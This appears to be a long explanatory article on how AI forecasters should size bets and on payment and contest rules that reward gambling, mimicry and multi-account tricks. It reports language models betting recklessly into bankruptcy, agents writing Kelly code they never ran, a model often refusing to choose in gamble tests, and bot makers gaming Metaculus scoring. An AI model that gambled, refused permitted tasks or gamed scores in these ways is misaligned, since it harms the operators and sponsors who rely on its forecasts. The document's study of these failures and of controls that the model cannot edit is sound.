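A forecaster that trades has to decide how much to buy as well as which side to take. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the share of capital that makes a bettor's money grow fastest over a long series of bets. If a contract costs *q* and the forecaster believes it will pay $1 with probability *p*, the share is:

*f* = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

If a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents and the bettor believes it has a 70% chance of paying out, the Kelly bet is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40% of capital. The bettor's capital grows by 40% after a win and shrinks by 40% after a loss.

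The formula assumes that the forecaster's estimate is correct. The next table shows the long-run growth per bet for a forecaster that estimates a 70% chance when the true chance is 70%, 60% or 50%.

| Share of capital staked | True chance 70% | True chance 60% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (quarter Kelly) | +3.6% | +1.5% | −0.5% |
| 20% (half Kelly) | +6.3% | +2.0% | −2.0% |
| **40% (full Kelly)** | **+8.6%** | **−0.2%** | **−8.3%** |
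| 80% (double Kelly) | −6.9% | −25.3% | −40.0% |

If the true chance is 60%, the forecaster bets on the right side but overestimates its edge by a factor of two. Full Kelly betting then loses money slowly, leaving a typical account with 78% of its starting capital after 100 such bets. A typical quarter-Kelly account would have grown to 4.5 times its starting capital. Betting too much costs more than betting too little. Even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right loses money in the long run if it stakes double the Kelly amount.

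These growth rates are for a typical account, which can shrink while the average across accounts grows. The full Kelly bettor in the middle column earns 8% per bet on average because a few accounts with long winning runs gain enormously. The proper betting rule of Gu and colleagues guarantees a profit only on average, so it does not by itself protect an operator with a single account.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a formula for how fast a Kelly bettor's money grows when its forecast may be wrong:

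growth = *D*(truth, price) − *D*(truth, forecast)

*D* measures how far a probability is from the truth under the logarithmic score. In the example, both the price and the forecast are 10 points from the true 60%. But the logarithmic score penalises errors near 0 and 100% more heavily, so the forecast's distance is 0.0226 and the price's is 0.0201. The price's distance minus the forecast's is the slightly negative growth in the table.

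Full Kelly betting therefore rewards a better logarithmic score, which does not always mean a better Brier score. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes. The market prices are 80, 10 and 10 cents, the forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecast has a better Brier score than the market, but a forecaster that uses it to bet by the Kelly formula loses an average of 28 cents per dollar, because it gives the most likely outcome only 4%, compared with the market's 10%.

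Most bettors who use the Kelly formula stake only a fraction of the amount it gives. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) reports that this is also standard in trading systems built on language models, because the full Kelly bet is so sensitive to errors in the estimate. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2012) shows that a fractional Kelly bettor behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a weighted average of its own forecast and the market price, where the fraction is the weight on its own forecast. With a forecast of 70% and a price of 50%, a quarter-Kelly bettor acts as though it believed 55%. An operator can therefore choose the fraction based on how much information its forecaster has added to the market price in the past.

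### How winnings become influence

Suppose forecasters A and B start with $100 each and place full Kelly bets against each other. A believes an event is 70% likely and B believes 40%. Their bets balance at a price of 55 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If the event happens, A ends up with $127.27 and B with $72.73. If A again believes 70% and B 40% about a similar event, the next price is 59 cents, because A now has more of the money.

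Bayes' rule makes the same adjustment. If an observer at first thought A and B equally likely to be right, then after seeing the event happen they would put the chance that A was right at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 64%, which is also A's share of the money. Beygelzimer and Langford show that this holds in general for a market of Kelly bettors, and that the price's total logarithmic score can never fall far behind the best single trader's. In a simulated series of events with a fixed true probability, the price moved towards that probability, as the theory predicts. When traders bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount, the price settles on an average that gives recent outcomes more weight. That may suit AI forecasters, because operators often replace their models, which can soon make old results irrelevant.

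The price becomes accurate slowly if the worse forecaster starts with most of the money. In the earlier example, a small operator with $100 said 80% and a large one with $10,000 said 50%. If they give the same answers to a series of questions and the true chance is 80% each time, the small operator typically needs about 24 questions to have as much money as the large one. If the true chance is 60% and the small operator says 60%, it needs about 229.

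Luck can also distort the market for a long time. Suppose two forecasters start with equal capital and each event has a true chance of 60%. One forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 70%. After 20 questions, the overconfident forecaster has a 25% chance of having more money than the other. After 100 questions, the chance is still about 13%.

A sponsor can get the benefits of this process without using anyone's real wealth by giving every forecaster the same imaginary balance. After each question, the sponsor multiplies each balance by the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and uses the new balances as weights in the combined forecast. Equal starting balances remove the effect of outside wealth, but luck still affects the weights. The sponsor should limit reports to between 1% and 99%, because a forecaster that reports 0% for an event that happens would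 otherwise lose all its weight permanently.

### Letting a model choose its bets

A language model that chooses its own stakes can lose a lot even if its forecasts are sound. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six small or older models on a slot machine. Each game began with $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the player lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. The models could stop at any time, and the best choice was to stop immediately.

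The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games when every bet was $10, and in 5% to 72% when they could bet any amount from $5 to $100. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma-2-9B were near the bottom of the second range, and Llama-3.1-8B was at the top. Each figure comes from 1,600 games per model, with 32 versions of the prompt.

Free choice also allowed bigger bets, which could have caused the bankruptcies. To check, the researchers set the same maximum bet for both groups. One group had to stake the maximum every time, and the other could stake any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the group with free choice still went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points. With a $70 maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash staked less per round when it could choose (an average of $48, compared with $65), but it played twice as many rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games instead of 20%.

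A further test on Llama-3.1-8B separated the freedoms involved.

| Who sets the stake | Games that ended in bankruptcy | Average rounds played |
|---|---|---|
| The game sets it at $70 | 2% | 1.0 |
| The model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | 1.9 |
| The model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | 15.9 |
| The model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | 15.1 |

The model went broke because it could choose a new stake after a loss. With a fixed $70 stake, it usually stopped after losing once. When it could choose a new stake, it always kept betting after its first loss, and it made many moderate bets, averaging $31, on a losing game.

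The slot machine experiment supports a fixed rule for adjusting the stake, but it does not show that the dollar amount should stay fixed. Any further bet on the slot machine was a mistake, whereas a forecaster with a real edge should bet again after a loss and stake fewer dollars, because the Kelly share now applies to a smaller balance. After a single loss, the six models raised the share of the balance they staked by an average of 58%. A Kelly bettor facing the same odds would have left that share unchanged.

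Giving the models the odds and the payout did not stop the bankruptcies, but telling them that the game lost money and that stopping was best reduced the gap between free and fixed betting from 76 points to 40 for Llama and from 20 to 2 for Gemini. In a related investment game, asking the models to set their own profit target nearly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19% to 36%, and the models often raised the target as they played. An operator that tells its agent to "aim for a 20% return" may cause the same behaviour.

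### Whether newer models do better

Lee and colleagues left larger, frontier models to future work, but Grady and colleagues tested five newer models on a related task in KellyBench. They gave each model a simulated bankroll, scaled to £100,000, to bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models had historical data and could write their own forecasting software. Each played the season five times, and every model lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs lost everything.

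Most of the losses came from forecasts that were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, which also included a margin of about 5%. Badly sized bets made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly formula in its reasoning, but nine runs used no systematic rule when they placed bets, and seven wrote code for the formula and never ran it. One Kimi K2.5 run wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly bets, could not get it to work with the betting tool, and then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

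The stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were more careful and never went bankrupt. One Opus run cut its Kelly fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after losses, and one GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after concluding that it could not beat the odds. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar caution in a poker experiment, where most of the six models became more cautious when they had fewer chips than the other players. The models also had distinct styles that lasted from session to session. GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered only about 18% to 23%.

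*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the most recent study of models' attitudes to risk. The researchers offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one, and found the sure amount at which each model switched. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral than older ones, and several switched almost exactly at the gamble's average value, however the researchers worded the question.

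The results changed when the sums grew. The table shows how much of a gamble's average value four models would give up to receive a certain amount instead. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value.

| Model | Gamble worth $10 on average | Gamble worth $10 million on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
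| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

A person with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would give up 13.4%. At the largest sums, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were therefore about as cautious as the operator who turned a belief of 0.8 into a report of 0.70. Nobody has shown that the models would shift their stated probabilities in the same way, but an operator cannot assume that a model tested with $10 will behave the same with $10 million.

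Some models were also more cautious when playing for a person than for themselves. Offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, Claude Opus 5 switched to the sure amount at 9.1 tokens when playing for itself and at 8.0 when playing for a person. Kimi K3's switching point fell from 9.6 to 7.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not change. Telling models that the tokens would determine something real, such as money for the person, usually made them more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. All the gambles had even odds and hypothetical payoffs, so they are only a rough guide to how a model would trade.

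In another experiment, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found weak and inconsistent loss aversion in nine models' choices, though most of the models preferred a sure amount to a gamble with the same average value.

A risk-neutral forecaster has no reason to misstate its probabilities under the Brier score, but risk neutrality can ruin a model that places bets. If the model believes an event is 70% likely, faces a price of 50 cents and wants the highest average balance, it should stake everything it has. Over ten such bets, its average balance grows 29-fold, but it has a 97% chance of going broke. Some older models have bet roughly this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, had models bet on which of two colours of box hid a coin. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked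 about 90% of their points whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. If a correct guess wins the amount staked, as in the usual version of the task, the Kelly bets are 20% and 80%. People staked about 25% at 6 to 4 and more as the odds improved.

The newest models can manage money better than a simple rule, at least in some settings. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tested 16 frontier models on ordering stock for a simulated business. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and the other 13 did not. Models often diagnosed a problem correctly in writing but did not change their orders, much as the KellyBench models wrote the Kelly formula and did not use it.

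### Giving the sizing to a program

*Beyond Forecasting* applied five rules to Raven-Agent's archived forecasts in a replay of 59 decisions. The rules differed in which trades they made and how much they staked.

| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stakes in proportion to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 where the edge exceeded 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
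| Raven's filters, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% |
| Raven's filters, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

The filters removed trades with old data, low confidence, little money in the market or too much exposure to the same event. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. With forecasts this poor, a large disagreement with the price is usually a large mistake, so the rule that staked the most on the largest edges lost the most. Gu and colleagues recommend buying contracts in proportion to the edge, but their guarantee applies only to forecasters that are more accurate than the price, so this result does not contradict theirs.

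The 15.9% gain is weak evidence for quarter-Kelly betting. It amounts to $131 on 42 trades, some of them unsettled and valued at the market price. Even after filtering, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.258. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.8% to 30.0%, but this assumes the trades were independent, and several of the agent's markets concerned the same oil price or the same politician. A larger set of 132 trades returned 5.9%, with an interval that includes zero, but every stake was $10, so it did not test the quarter-Kelly rule. The large loss from edge-proportional betting is more convincing, since it stayed above 50% when any single trade was left out.

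One of Raven's trades shows why betting a fraction of the Kelly bet may not be enough. In March 2026 the agent put the chance that oil would stay below $100 that month at 82%, while the market put it at 34.6%. The full Kelly bet was 72.5% of the account. A quarter of that was still 18.1%, or $1,812 of a $10,000 account, based on a single forecast that differed from the market by 47 points.

### A procedure for sizing bets

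Suppose an operator has $10,000, its model gives an event a 70% chance, and a contract on that event costs 50 cents. The operator could set the stake as follows.

1. **Get the forecast first.** Ask the model for a probability before showing it the account balance, and store the answer. Text about money can change how cautious a model is.

2. **Blend it with the price.** Start by giving the forecast a weight of one quarter, which turns 70% into 55%. Raise the weight only if a higher one would have produced better logarithmic scores on a large set of settled questions.

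3. **Calculate the Kelly bet after fees.** With Kalshi's fee of 1.75 cents, the contract costs 51.75 cents. At a blended belief of 55%, the Kelly bet is 6.7% of the account, or about $674. Don't take a quarter of this again. The blend has already done that, and doing it twice would leave about a sixteenth of the original bet.

4. **Cap the loss from each event.** Add up all positions that would lose money for the same reason, including contracts with different names, and limit the total. A 5% cap reduces this bet to $500. Prediction Arena's 15% cap applied to each market separately, so it could not stop several related positions from losing together. If the order book has only $200 of contracts near the quoted price, buy only those.

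5. **Fix what happens after a loss.** Recalculate every limit from the current balance, so that a $500 loss lowers the next cap to $475. Stop opening positions when the account has fallen by a set amount from its peak, such as 20%, and require a person to restart it. With a 5% cap, five maximum losses in a row would trigger the stop. Both percentages are illustrations, and the operator should base its own on the loss it could afford.

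6. **Enforce the limits outside the prompt.** Give the exchange password to a separate program that checks each order, and make sure the model cannot edit that program. Raven-Agent's software does this with limits on each trade, each event and the whole account. It also sells any position that has lost a set share of its cost, but the replay held every position to the end and so did not test that rule. Selling after a fall in price can lock in a loss when the forecast is still right, so an operator should test such a rule before using it.

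7. **Test the controls with bad orders.** Before trading, send the program an order for 98% of the account, a duplicate order and one based on yesterday's price, and check that it rejects all three. Then run the model on simulated balances as large as the one it will manage, since its behaviour with $10 may not carry over.

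## Payment rules that reward gambling

An operator that bets its own money loses that money when a reckless bet fails. Many schemes instead let the forecaster trade with someone else's money, or offer it a prize for doing well with no penalty for doing badly. A gamble can then earn the operator more than an honest forecast would.

### Keeping the gains and leaving the losses

Suppose a sponsor gives an operator $10,000 to trade with, pays it 20% of any profit, and bears all the losses. The operator's forecaster finds a contract priced at 50 cents that has a 70% chance of paying $1. Staking $500 on it makes the account $200 on average, and the operator's share averages $70. If the operator instead stakes the whole $10,000 on a fairly priced coin flip, it earns $2,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1,000. The coin flip needs no forecast and costs the sponsor $1,000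 on average, but it pays the operator about 14 times as much. The operator prefers it because limited liability lets the operator share the profits without bearing the losses.

Limited liability also removes a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. Suppose the sponsor uses the Brier payment with a 75-cent entry charge but collects the charge only at settlement, so an operator that owes money can refuse to pay. The table shows the results for a forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely.

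| Report | Net payment if the event happens | Net payment if it does not | Average if the operator pays its losses | Average if it walks away from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 cents | 0 cents | 0 cents | 0 cents |
| **0.7** | **+16 cents** | **−24 cents** | **+4 cents** | **+11.2 cents** |
| 0.9 | +24 cents | −56 cents | 0 cents | +16.8 cents |
| 1.0 | +25 cents | −75 cents | −5 cents | +17.5 cents |

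An operator that can refuse to pay does best by reporting 1.0. The sponsor can fix this by collecting the 75 cents in advance, but a deposit is much less effective when the sponsor pays a share of trading profit.

### Faking a record with fair bets

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) asked whether any fee could attract skilled fund managers and keep out unskilled ones if investors see only the returns. They showed that an unskilled manager can copy a skilled one's record for years without knowing how the skilled manager achieved it.

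An agent can build a record of steady returns on a prediction market by making fair bets that usually win. Suppose an event has a 90.9% chance of happening and the contract costs 90.9 cents. An agent that spends $10,000 on 11,000 contracts has a 90.9% chance of ending up with $11,000, a 10% return, and otherwise loses everything. If it makes one such bet a year, it has a 62% chance (0.909⁵) of five straight years of 10% returns and a 39% chance of ten. Foster and Young's manager does the same with options, selling other investors insurance against a fall in the stock market and losing the fund if that fall happens.

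If a skilled manager multiplies clients' money by *M* over some period, beyond what a safe investment would earn, a mimic has at least a 1/*M* chance of matching that record and collecting the same fees. In Foster and Young's example, a fund starts with $100 million, safe investments earn 5% a year, and the manager takes the common hedge-fund fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the profit above the safe return. Over ten years, a manager who reliably beats the safe return by 10% earns more than $80 million. A mimic earns more than $40 million on average, although its bets gain its clients nothing on average.

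Foster and Young point out that a manager who sincerely mistakes luck for skill does investors the same harm as a deliberate mimic. A developer who tests many trading agents and keeps those that win most often could end up with one that buys 91-cent contracts, without intending to fake a record.

### Why late bonuses, clawbacks and deposits fall short

Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. A mimic can still collect the bonus, because its fund rises every year until it collapses.

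Paying the bonus only at the end does not solve the problem either. If the $100 million fund survives ten years, the bonus is $43.3 million. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) calls this the expected bonus, but the fund has only a 39% chance of surviving, so the average is about $16.7 million. That is still a large reward for no skill, and the manager also collects the 2% fee along the way. The paper reports that mimics can still capture a substantial part of the fees under contracts with clawbacks, which make a manager return earlier bonuses after a loss.

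Requiring the operator to invest its own money alongside the sponsor's does not deter a risk-neutral mimic. A fair bet loses nothing on average, so the mimic expects to get its own money back and earns the fee on everyone else's. A cautious mimic can reduce its risk by running several funds with unrelated bets, which keeps its total income close to the average.

A penalty for failure comes closest to working. Suppose the sponsor pays $10,000 for a five-year record of 10% returns, and an operator that falls short forfeits a deposit. A mimic has a 62% chance of the $10,000 and a 38% chance of losing the deposit, so it stays away only if the deposit exceeds $16,380. A skilled operator never loses the deposit here but can't trade with that money for five years. At 10% a year, $16,380 would have earned it $10,000. A deposit just large enough to deter the mimic therefore also deters the skilled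 operator, and Foster and Young prove that this holds for any such contract when the mimic is risk-neutral.

The proof is less discouraging for prediction markets than for hedge funds, because it assumes that a skilled operator could earn the same return on the deposit by trading with it. Mispriced contracts are often scarce, and an operator that has already bought all it can find loses only the interest on its deposit. If the sponsor pays that interest, a deposit of $20,000 would turn away a risk-neutral mimic and cost the skilled operator very little. But Foster and Young's skilled manager never has a bad year. Real forecasters would sometimes lose the deposit through bad luck, and some would stay away for that reason.

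### What a sponsor can check in an AI system

Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers need to show more than a track record, for example their strategies and the risks they are taking. Hedge funds often refuse to disclose this information, but a sponsor of AI forecasters can require it as a condition of entry.

A contract can lose no more than its price, so the sponsor can easily calculate the most that a set of positions could lose. The sponsor should add up losses that share a cause, as an operator should when sizing its own bets, because forty contracts at 91 cents may all depend on the same court ruling.

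The sponsor can also hold the account itself and have a program block any trade that could leave the account more than 20% below its value at the start of the year. An agent making fair bets then has at most a two-in-three chance of gaining 10% in a year, because it must risk losing 20% to gain 10%. Its best chance of doing so five years in a row falls from 62% to 13%. The sponsor also keeps at least 80% of its money in the first bad year.

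A sponsor who reads an AI forecaster's code can find a rule that doubles the stake after each loss, but will learn less about a language model's judgement, which depends on the model's weights. The sponsor can learn more by running the same system on hundreds of new questions. An investor has no equivalent test for a fund manager, whose past year cannot be rerun with different questions.

The sponsor can choose the questions and require a probability forecast for each. A mimic that copies the market price then scores exactly the same as the market, however many of its contracts pay out. If it claims 99% for events that happen 91% of the time, it gains a little on most of them and loses far more on the rest. Over 100 unrelated questions, it should have about nine of these large losses, but a record of five questions could easily contain none. Archived forecasts are useful only if the operator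 supplies all of them and proves that it made them before the outcomes were known.

These checks make mimicry much harder, but the sponsor also has to base payment on what it checked. If it inspects the forecasts but pays 20% of trading profits, the operator still gains from taking risks within the program's limits.

### Prizes for coming first

A contest that gives its prize to the best score also rewards gambling, even when the score is proper. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event is 70% likely. If both report 0.7, they tie and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 0.71, it scores better whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 70%. Its average Brier payment falls by only a hundredth of a cent. A rival that expects this will report 0.72, and each has a reason to go higher than the other until both report 1.0.

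*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating a rival. These forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their true beliefs. The prize does not have to be money, since a startup that sells forecasts may value first place on a public leaderboard more than the payment.

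Some contestants openly plan for this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Gambling becomes more attractive as the number of contestants grows. Suppose luck typically moves an honest forecaster's total score by 10 points either way. A forecaster of equal skill that exaggerates has an average score 5 points lower, but its typical swing is 15 points. Against one honest rival, exaggerating cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 39%. Against 99 honest rivals, exaggerating raises that chance from 1% to almost 3%, because beating so many rivals takes an unusually high score.

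In a large field, a forecaster can also gain by taking the unpopular side. If ten forecasters all believe 70%, they can settle into seven reporting 100% and three reporting 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and none can do better by changing its report. The average is still 70%, but no single report is useful to the sponsor. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a plain average of honest ones. They add that the best methods for combining forecasts do better than a plain average and can use honest reports.

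Adding questions reduces the reward for exaggerating on all of them. Suppose the two forecasters face 20 unrelated questions and correctly believe that each has a 70% chance of resolving yes. If one reports 0.71 on every question and the other reports 0.70, the exaggerator wins only 42% of the time. But if it reports 0.71 on one question and matches its rival on the other 19, that one question decides the contest, and it again wins 70% of the time. In practice, a forecaster rarely knows its rival's reports this exactly.

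*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that contestants may not be even roughly honest when there are many questions, although many organisers assume they will be. A forecaster that is far ahead gains by being too cautious, which is the opposite of gambling. For example, a good forecaster might know that the likelier outcome of each of 20 questions has a 70% chance, while its only rival answers 50% to everything.

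| Good forecaster's report on the likelier outcome | Chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| **70% (honest)** | **83%** |
| 60% | 92% |
| 51% | 95% |

A report of 51% beats the rival whenever the more likely outcome occurs on more than half the questions. The good forecaster accepts a worse average score for a better chance of finishing ahead, so the sponsor receives a forecast of 51% when the forecaster's own estimate is 70%.

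Monroe and colleagues prove that this kind of hedging can persist no matter how many questions a contest has. In one of their examples, with at least 32 questions, the good forecaster believes 90% and its rivals stay near 50%. The good forecaster does better by reporting 70% than by staying close to 90%. The gain is tiny, since an honest forecaster would already win more than 99.9% of the time with 32 questions. But the forecaster still has no incentive to be honest, and the sponsor gets forecasts that are 20 points away from what the forecaster believes.

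More encouragingly, Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will report close to their beliefs if each thinks it could win and is unsure enough about the events and its rival's skill. These conditions fit a contest with a moderate number of questions and closely matched entrants. With too many questions, the difference in skill becomes obvious and the leader has a reason to hedge again. The proof covers only two contestants, so the result may not hold for a field of a hundred bots.

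### A lottery for each question

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the best strategy if it picks the winner by a fixed rule, without chance. Their alternative is a lottery called ELF. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of the prize is:

chance of winning = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

The chances always add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the three forecasters from the earlier drug-approval example.

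| | A (reports 0.8) | B (reports 0.6) | C (reports 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the prize if approved | 38.8% | 32.8% | 28.3% |
| Chance of the prize if not approved | 22.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% |

A forecaster can change only its own score, so it maximises its chance of winning by reporting what it believes. If two forecasters both believe 70% and one reports 71% instead, its chance of winning now falls from 50% to 49.995%. As with payment in lottery tickets, the operator's attitude to risk doesn't matter. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would not work, because the total depends on the outcome and would push reports towards the less likely outcome.

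The disadvantage is that the prize often goes to someone other than the best forecaster. Even a forecaster with a perfect score whose rivals all score zero has only a 2/*n* chance of winning, or 2% in a field of 100. With several questions, the sponsor can average each forecaster's chances of winning across them and hold one draw, which keeps reports honest even if the questions are related. Each forecaster's chance of winning is still at most 2/*n*.

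A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough unrelated questions, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins, but that can take thousands of questions. Suppose one of two honest forecasters has a Brier payment 2 cents higher on average, and the difference between them typically varies by 20 cents from question to question. After 300 questions, the better forecaster has about a 96% chance of having the higher total score but only a 64% chance of having won more lotteries. Raising the second chance to 96% would take about 7,500 questions. In a field of 100, a forecaster whose average payment is 10 cents higher than the others' wins each lottery 1.1% of the time. Over 300 questions, it wins 3.3 lotteries on average, compared with about 3 for a typical rival.

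I-ELF also no longer guarantees honest forecasts when questions are linked, such as several about one election. Neither version works with an unbounded score such as the logarithmic score. A sponsor could limit forecasts to between 1% and 99% and rescale the scores, but this would shrink most of the differences between forecasters and make luck matter even more.

These lotteries depend too much on chance for a sponsor that mainly wants to find the best AI system. Paying every forecaster according to its score gives the same incentive for honesty without a random draw. Witkowski and colleagues note that organisers like a single prize because it attracts publicity and is cheaper to administer. A lottery suits a sponsor that can award only one prize and cares more about getting honest forecasts than about who wins.

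### How Metaculus pays its bots

Metaculus runs the best-known contests for AI forecasters. It holds three main tournaments a year, each with a prize pool of about $50,000, and two-week MiniBench contests worth about $1,000. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus scored 173 bots, including those it ran itself, on 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament and ranked them by total peer score. A peer score is 100 times the average gap between a bot's logarithmic score and those of the other bots.

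Under the standard prize rule in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, each forecaster's share of the pool is proportional to the square of its total peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. Metaculus (2025) applies its standard scoring rules to every contest whose page doesn't set different ones. Under the prize rule, the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, with 5,442 points, would earn 6% more than the runner-up and about twice as much as the tenth-place bot. A winner-take-all prize would have depended heavily on luck, since the scores of the top ten were too close to separate statistically.

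Entry is free and nobody can owe money, so bot makers have limited liability. Squaring each bot's total score also rewards variance, because the average of a squared total equals the square of the average plus the variance. This hardly matters for the leading bots. GreeneiBot2's results from question to question suggest that luck moves its total by about 540 points, so variance would contribute only about 1% of its expected prize.

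A bot that is no better than average has more reason to gamble, because it gets paid when it is lucky and loses nothing when it isn't. But with the same amount of luck, it would expect only about 0.5% of the winner's prize, or about 2% if exaggeration doubled the swings in its score without lowering its average. If the top ten shared the whole $50,000, that 2% would be roughly $150. The calculation supports Metaculus's description of the rule as effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters, with a small reward for exaggeration near a score of zero. A MiniBench contest has only about 60 questions, so variance would make up about 5% of a leading bot's expected prize under the same rule.

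An earlier Metaculus contest was more likely to reward gambling. Metaculus divided $43,500 in prize money according to rank and told contestants that reporting their true beliefs would maximize their expected score. That was correct, but a contestant who wanted the money had to think about rank.

Metaculus ranks bots by their total score instead of their average, so a bot can't rank high by getting lucky on a few questions and then stopping. In spring, FutureSearch's bot had an average good enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st.

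Some bot makers have also gained points without skill or luck. Some Metaculus questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, asked for a smooth curve over all possible values. Bot makers put all the probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more accurate. When Metaculus notices this, it converts the question to a format with separate whole-number answers.

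### One operator, many accounts

Limited liability becomes much more dangerous when an operator can have several accounts. Suppose a sponsor gives $10,000 to each of two agents run by the same operator, and pays the operator 20% of any profit each agent makes. The agents bet everything on opposite sides of the same 50-cent contract. One doubles its money and the other loses everything, so the operator is certain to collect $2,000 and the sponsor is left with $18,000. If the sponsor had calculated the operator's pay from the combined result, it would have owed nothing.

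An operator can also use opposed bets to manufacture a track record with its own money. Suppose it gives $100 each to 32 agents and has half of them bet everything on "yes" and half on "no" in a contract with even odds. The 16 winners then split the same way on the next contract, and the operator repeats this until one agent has been right five times in a row. Without fees, that agent has turned $100 into $3,200, which is the total the 32 agents started with. If every order pays Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade, the agent ends up with about $2,700, and the record has cost the operator about $500.

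The surviving agent risked its whole balance five times, and the exchange's records would confirm it. But the stake proves nothing, because the operator doesn't show the accounts that lost.

A developer can gamble by accident when it tests many versions of a bot and publishes the best. If 100 versions with no skill each make 20 even bets on unrelated events, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets 15 or more right. The developer should therefore disclose how many versions it tried.

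Contests have the same weakness. On a single question, an operator with two accounts can report 0 from one and 1 from the other, and one of them will have a perfect score. Covering every combination of outcomes takes 1,024 accounts for ten questions and over a million for 20, so this is impractical in longer contests. Adding questions to an event lottery doesn't remove the advantage of extra accounts, because every account starts with an equal chance. Against nine equally good rivals, an operator wins 10% of the time with one account and 53% of the time with ten.

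For its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus allowed each user one prize-eligible bot and required bot makers to let its staff inspect their code (Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*). Its general rules disqualify anyone who enters a contest more than once. A limit per user may still let colleagues enter one bot each. The summer 2024 bot tournament instead allowed only one bot per person or team. In spring 2026, two bots with the startup Preseen's name finished second and fifth, so one company's systems can hold several places on a leaderboard, though they may not all be eligible for prizes.

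Besides verifying who controls each account, a sponsor should have operators register every agent before the first question opens, and count the results of any that drop out. It should also retest promising agents, because the survivor of the 32 coin-flippers has only a 3% chance of getting the next five even bets right. The sponsor must choose the new questions itself, because an agent that picks its own bets could buy five 91-cent contracts and have a 62% chance of winning all five.

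## Herding, copying and shared errors

Limiting each operator to one account does not guarantee independent forecasts. Suppose ten operators each put the chance of a drug approval at 70%. If each has different evidence, their forecasts together justify a figure well above 70%. If all ten run the same language model on the same news article, the sponsor effectively has only one forecast. The sponsor needs to know why the operators agree before deciding how far to trust their forecasts and what to pay for them.

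Forecasters can agree because they learn from one another's bets, protect their reputations, copy to save money, or run models with similar training. They can also collude, which requires different defences.

### Learning from earlier bets

Suppose forecasters bet in turn on a yes-or-no question at fixed, even odds. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier bets. The first two bet on "yes". The third has evidence for "no", but it can infer that the first two had evidence for "yes". Two pieces of evidence for "yes" and one for "no" make "yes" 70% likely, so the third bets on "yes" too. It would have bet on "yes" whatever its own evidence was, so the fourth learns nothing from that bet. The fourth therefore makes the same calculation and bets on "yes", as does everyone after it.

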